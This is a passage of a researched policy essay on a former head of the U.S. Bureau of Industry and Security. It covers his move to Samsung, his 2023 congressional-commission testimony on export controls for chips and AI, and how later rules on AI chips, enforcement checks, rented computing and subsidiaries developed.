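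Companies have practical reasons to hire people like Hull. Nam (2026), in *Companies tap ex-diplomats to step up US lobbying*, found that South Korean firms are recruiting former diplomats because American policy increasingly affects their business decisions. The firms want people who can anticipate new rules and explain the company's interests in Washington, where one of them, Doosan, plans to spend about $6 million on an office. The government can benefit too, because an exporter that understands a complicated rule is less likely to break it by accident. A long ban on working in the field after leaving office would also make it harder to recruit specialists for political jobs that may last only a year or two.

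Critics of such moves usually object that officials may go easy on companies that could later hire them, and that large firms can buy access that smaller ones cannot afford. There is little in Hull's record to support the first concern. The August 2020 Huawei rule covered foreign-made chips generally, including Samsung's, and he joined Samsung about five years later. The concern about access is more serious. A former head of BIS knows how the departments bargain over a licence and which arguments persuade them, and that knowledge outlasts any one-year ban. Officials from both parties have made similar moves. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau under President Biden and is not a lawyer, joined the law firm Covington (2025) as a senior adviser on export controls and foreign investment within months of leaving office.

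## His public views on export controls, chips and AI

Hull gave his fullest public account of his views on export controls in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 13 April 2023. He appeared as a visiting fellow of the National Security Institute and said he spoke only for himself. He does not seem to have published anything comparable since he moved to Amazon and then Samsung, so his views may have changed.

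### When to act with allies and when to act alone

In his written testimony, Hull described export controls as "a time-limited solution" because technology advances and rivals find ways around the rules. His example was the December 2020 listing of SMIC, which was meant to limit exports of items "uniquely required" to make chips below 10 nanometres. That threshold was then two generations behind the leading edge, but the industry reaches a new generation about every two years. He therefore wanted the government to combine controls with limits on investment and faster innovation at home.

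He also thought the United States could no longer do much alone. His motto was "multi- or plurilateral where we can, unilateral where we must". He used "multilateral" for formal groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and "plurilateral" for an ad hoc group of the few countries that supply a particular technology. He said national security must win if a decision was close. That principle is hard to apply because companies and officials often disagree about whether a decision is close.

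At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked where the United States could still act alone. Hull gave the 2020 Huawei chip rules as an example. In one of his few accounts of his own bureau's reasoning, he said officials had first studied the market for chipmaking equipment and found that American companies held, as he remembered, more than 90 per cent of it. They concluded that Huawei's suppliers would have few alternatives.

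There was also a debate about adding a fifth formal regime, aimed at China, to the four that already coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. These regimes are large and seek consensus, so a single member can hold up a change. Russia belongs to some of them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*, the missile technology regime held its October 2021 meeting in Sochi, Russia, less than five months before the invasion of Ukraine.

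Hull doubted that a fifth regime would work, because American allies disagreed too much about China and some lacked the legal powers to impose similar controls. He suggested helping them draft laws and sharing intelligence with them. In *Emily Weinstein's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, instead recommended turning the cooperation over Ukraine into a permanent regime with aims beyond non-proliferation.

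Both drew on the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when 38 governments joined the United States in restricting exports to Russia and Belarus without creating a new export control regime. That supports Hull's point that countries can act together quickly when they agree. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same on China, because these governments were responding to a war in Europe and many of them trade heavily with China.

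Another commissioner, James Mann, asked whether countries left out of such a group would move closer to China. Hull thought they were probably doing so anyway and named the United Arab Emirates. The US government has since tried to build closer ties with the Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* described the bureau's part in negotiating AI partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which included security commitments on exports of advanced chips.

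### Why he finds AI hard to control

Hull thought the government was generally good at identifying sensitive technologies but struggled with AI and quantum computing, partly because experts could not agree on the state of the art. When BIS asked for advice on emerging technologies in 2018, many respondents said AI and quantum computing did not count as emerging.

Deciding how much a control should cover was also hard. Hull said few people would want BIS to spend time on a phone's voice assistant, but they might feel differently if similar technology let soldiers launch munitions by voice command. A rule that described only the software would cover both.

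Hull's third reason was foreign availability. The United States led in several AI technologies but had no monopoly, so some controls could be self-defeating. Finally, BIS had to act at the right time. Controlling a technology while people are still researching it may slow American progress, but officials can take a while to recognise a military use, and by then the technology may have spread.

Hull admitted that he had no strong answer on how to control AI. He thought the easiest approach, though he was not sure it was the most effective, was to control AI by end use and end user, and to require a licence to send products above set thresholds to certain destinations. An American company selling an AI product would have to ask who the buyer was and what it planned to do with the product. If the product was powerful enough, the company would need a licence to sell it to a country such as China,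 whatever the buyer answered. In deciding on licences, BIS would consider whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere.

The part of this plan that depends on the buyer has an obvious weakness, because a Chinese company that buys software for civilian work can pass it to the army, as Hull himself had said when discussing military-civil fusion. A threshold avoids this problem, but it has to be based on something officials can measure. That is much easier for chips, which have a known processing speed, than for software.

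American policy has mostly taken the same approach, controlling chips. BIS never enforced the control on model weights in its AI diffusion rule. Other kinds of AI have also proved difficult to control. In 2020 the bureau asked for comments on its controls on surveillance technology, and two years later it was still considering whether to add facial recognition and machine learning tools.

### The October 2022 chip controls

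In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese companies make such chips. Hull said the aim was to keep Chinese chipmakers two generations behind the leading edge. He thought these were perhaps the most effective controls the government had yet imposed on China's chip industry. He added that early signs were good but comprehensive data were not public.

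The United States imposed its controls without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, which also make important chipmaking machines. The Wire China reported that Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, called acting alone "a down payment" while talks continued. By the end of January 2023, both governments had agreed to follow. Hull considered their participation essential because China could otherwise have bought their machines, but he expected their controls to be narrower than the American ones.

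He was right about that. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments disagreed over which companies and tools to restrict and whether their citizens could service machines in China. The Dutch and Japanese later tightened their rules, but by less than Washington wanted, and many analysts thought they did so reluctantly. The case only partly supports Hull's preference for small groups, because the United States had acted alone and pressured its allies before they agreed.

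Shortly before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing, the press reported that Nvidia was designing chips around the new controls. According to the hearing transcript, Commissioner Michael Wessel saw this as an attempt to get around the rules, but Hull disagreed. Hull said that a company that stayed below the threshold was complying, and that tighter rules would be a separate discussion. He had not been involved in setting the threshold but assumed that officials had considered what China could buy elsewhere.

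Six months later BIS tightened the rules and banned the modified chips, the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, a source told The Wire China, but the White House and three other departments refused. Hull was surely right that Nvidia had followed the rules, but until BIS changed them, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that the government later decided were too powerful to sell.

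Hull wanted companies to help officials choose such thresholds in advance. In his experience, they usually opposed a new control outright and offered useful suggestions only after it came out. A former Commerce official similarly complained to The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn". But Hull accepted that the government could rarely give companies much notice, because their customers would stockpile. Huawei reportedly did not use up its stockpile of advanced chips until the end of 2022, more than three and a half years after BIS listed it.

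BIS tightened the controls again in 2024, including on the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips. But in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell China two AI chips it had banned, the H20 and the MI308, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese chipmaking more than Chinese AI. Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official under Hull, said they had slowed China's production of the most advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). In The Wire China's June 2026 interview, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, the interviewer noted that Chinese AI companies were level with American rivals by some measures, though the gap might have grown recently. Estevez replied that the effect of controls fades with time and that a country must keep advancing its own technology. Hull had told the commission much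 the same thing.

Borman and Estevez both helped to run the controls, so they had reason to judge them favorably. It is also impossible to know how far Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls, or with tighter ones. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, and there is growing evidence that smugglers have also brought in restricted chips.

### Enforcement and rented chips

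To show how little BIS could check, Hull compared the 1,030 end-use checks the bureau completed in the fiscal year ending September 2021 with that year's 41,446 licences, a rate of about 2.5 per cent. In an end-use check, officials verify who will receive an item or what the recipient is doing with it.

Hull's written testimony describes the 41,446 as licences "processed" in one place and "granted" in another, and at the hearing he said "issued". Only "processed" is right, because the figure counts applications. BIS approved 86 per cent of them, returned 12.3 per cent without action and denied 1.7 per cent, according to *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, a summary of the bureau's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That makes about 35,600 approvals, or 2.9 checks for every 100 approvals. Excluding the 120 checks that BIS made before shipment, the rate is about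 2.6 per cent, so his mistake makes little difference to the argument.

The rate was similar in other years. In fiscal 2020, most of which fell within Hull's time in charge, BIS made 987 checks against 37,895 applications. In fiscal 2022, it made 1,151 against 40,765.

These percentages do not measure how much trade the bureau examines, because one licence can cover several shipments and officials concentrate on risky places. Nearly three-quarters of the checks in fiscal 2021 took place in seven locations, including China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. In fiscal 2022 a quarter of checks led to further action, such as a licence denial or an investigation. The proportion would probably be lower for exports in general, but it is high enough to suggest that more checks would find more problems.

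Checks in China are particularly difficult because officials need the Chinese government's approval and often wait a long time for it. Hull welcomed a 2022 rule that lets BIS put companies on the Entity List if their government persistently prevents checks. He also wanted heavier penalties, more money for data analysis and more use of denial orders, which ban an offender from exporting anything from the United States. BIS issued 10 denial orders in fiscal 2020, 33 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. Its civil penalties fell over the same years from $32.9 million to $9.8 million and then to $1.9 million, though one large case can distort a year's total. In 2025 Borman was still calling for better data on controlled goods leaving third countries.

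Citing the Financial Times, Hull also warned that Chinese AI companies on the Entity List were using intermediaries to rent restricted chips. Some computing centres backed by the Chinese state had reportedly stockpiled Nvidia chips and were letting blacklisted companies rent access to them. End-use checks are badly suited to finding this, because an inspector who visits a data centre may find every chip where it should be and still not know who is using it over the network.

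BIS acted on this more than three and a half years later, having long held that renting out computing power was not an export. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese AI developers had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips that they could not import. The rule addresses that practice, but it cannot recover chips already stockpiled inside China. It also depends on knowing who the customer is, and a Chinese company may be able to hide behind an intermediary, as Hull had warned.

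### His three proposals

Hull's most tentative proposal was to study a single licensing system for weapons and dual-use goods. An exporter unsure whether the State Department's rules or the bureau's apply must ask for a ruling before seeking a licence. The bureau worked on 226 of these requests in fiscal 2021. Alex Wong, the commission's vice chairman, thought that was very few. Hull replied that the requests could take months each and often involved technology of interest to America's adversaries.

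Wong's objection is serious because a merger would reorganise two large systems to speed up a few hundred cases a year. Even the Obama administration's overhaul of export controls did not produce a single system. Hull called only for a study because he did not know the State Department's side well and expected unintended consequences. He was also wary of large reorganisations. When Randall Schriver, another commissioner, asked whether export controls fitted badly with the Commerce Department's job of promoting business, Hull defended keeping them there.

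Hull was firmer that the export-control lists should not determine which deals investors must report to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. He thought the lists grew too slowly. Of the 42 emerging and foundational technologies that BIS had identified for control by September 2022, 41 were subject to multilateral controls, which can take years to agree on. He wanted Congress to require short filings for deals across whole sectors, wherever the buyer was based, because Chinese owners can conceal their identity.

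Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, who testified beside him, had independently reached much the same conclusion. She argued that some emerging technologies were too hard to define in the technical detail a control list needs. But a detailed list lets an investor look up a product and know whether to file. A rule for whole sectors would be vaguer and would cover many harmless deals, including purchases by companies from allied countries. Hull expected the short form to let CFIUS clear those quickly. His proposal also reversed part of the legislation he had worked on in the House.

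His third proposal, which has had the most direct follow-up, was to restrict all of a listed company's subsidiaries automatically. BIS named subsidiaries separately, so a company could avoid the restrictions by changing a name or address or by using an unlisted subsidiary. Hull thought the burden should fall on the exporter, which would have to go to BIS if it wanted to deal with a harmless subsidiary. He cited as a model the Treasury's sanctions rule, which covers any company at least half owned by a sanctioned party.

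The main argument against this is that exporters would have to trace the ownership of their foreign customers, which is especially hard in China. Three weeks before the hearing, the press reported that Chinese authorities had raided an American firm that does such research. But Hull thought the raid was a reason to make exporters show more before shipping sensitive goods. He conceded that he had no complete solution for companies that hide their owners.

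In September 2025 BIS adopted a version of the idea, the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List together owned 50 per cent or more. Exporters unsure who owned a customer had to resolve the doubt or get a licence. The rule was narrower than Hull's preferred version, since a listed company could escape it by reducing its stake to 49 per cent.

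China objected strongly, and the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The 50 per cent test was due to apply again after 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. It is uncertain whether BIS did so.
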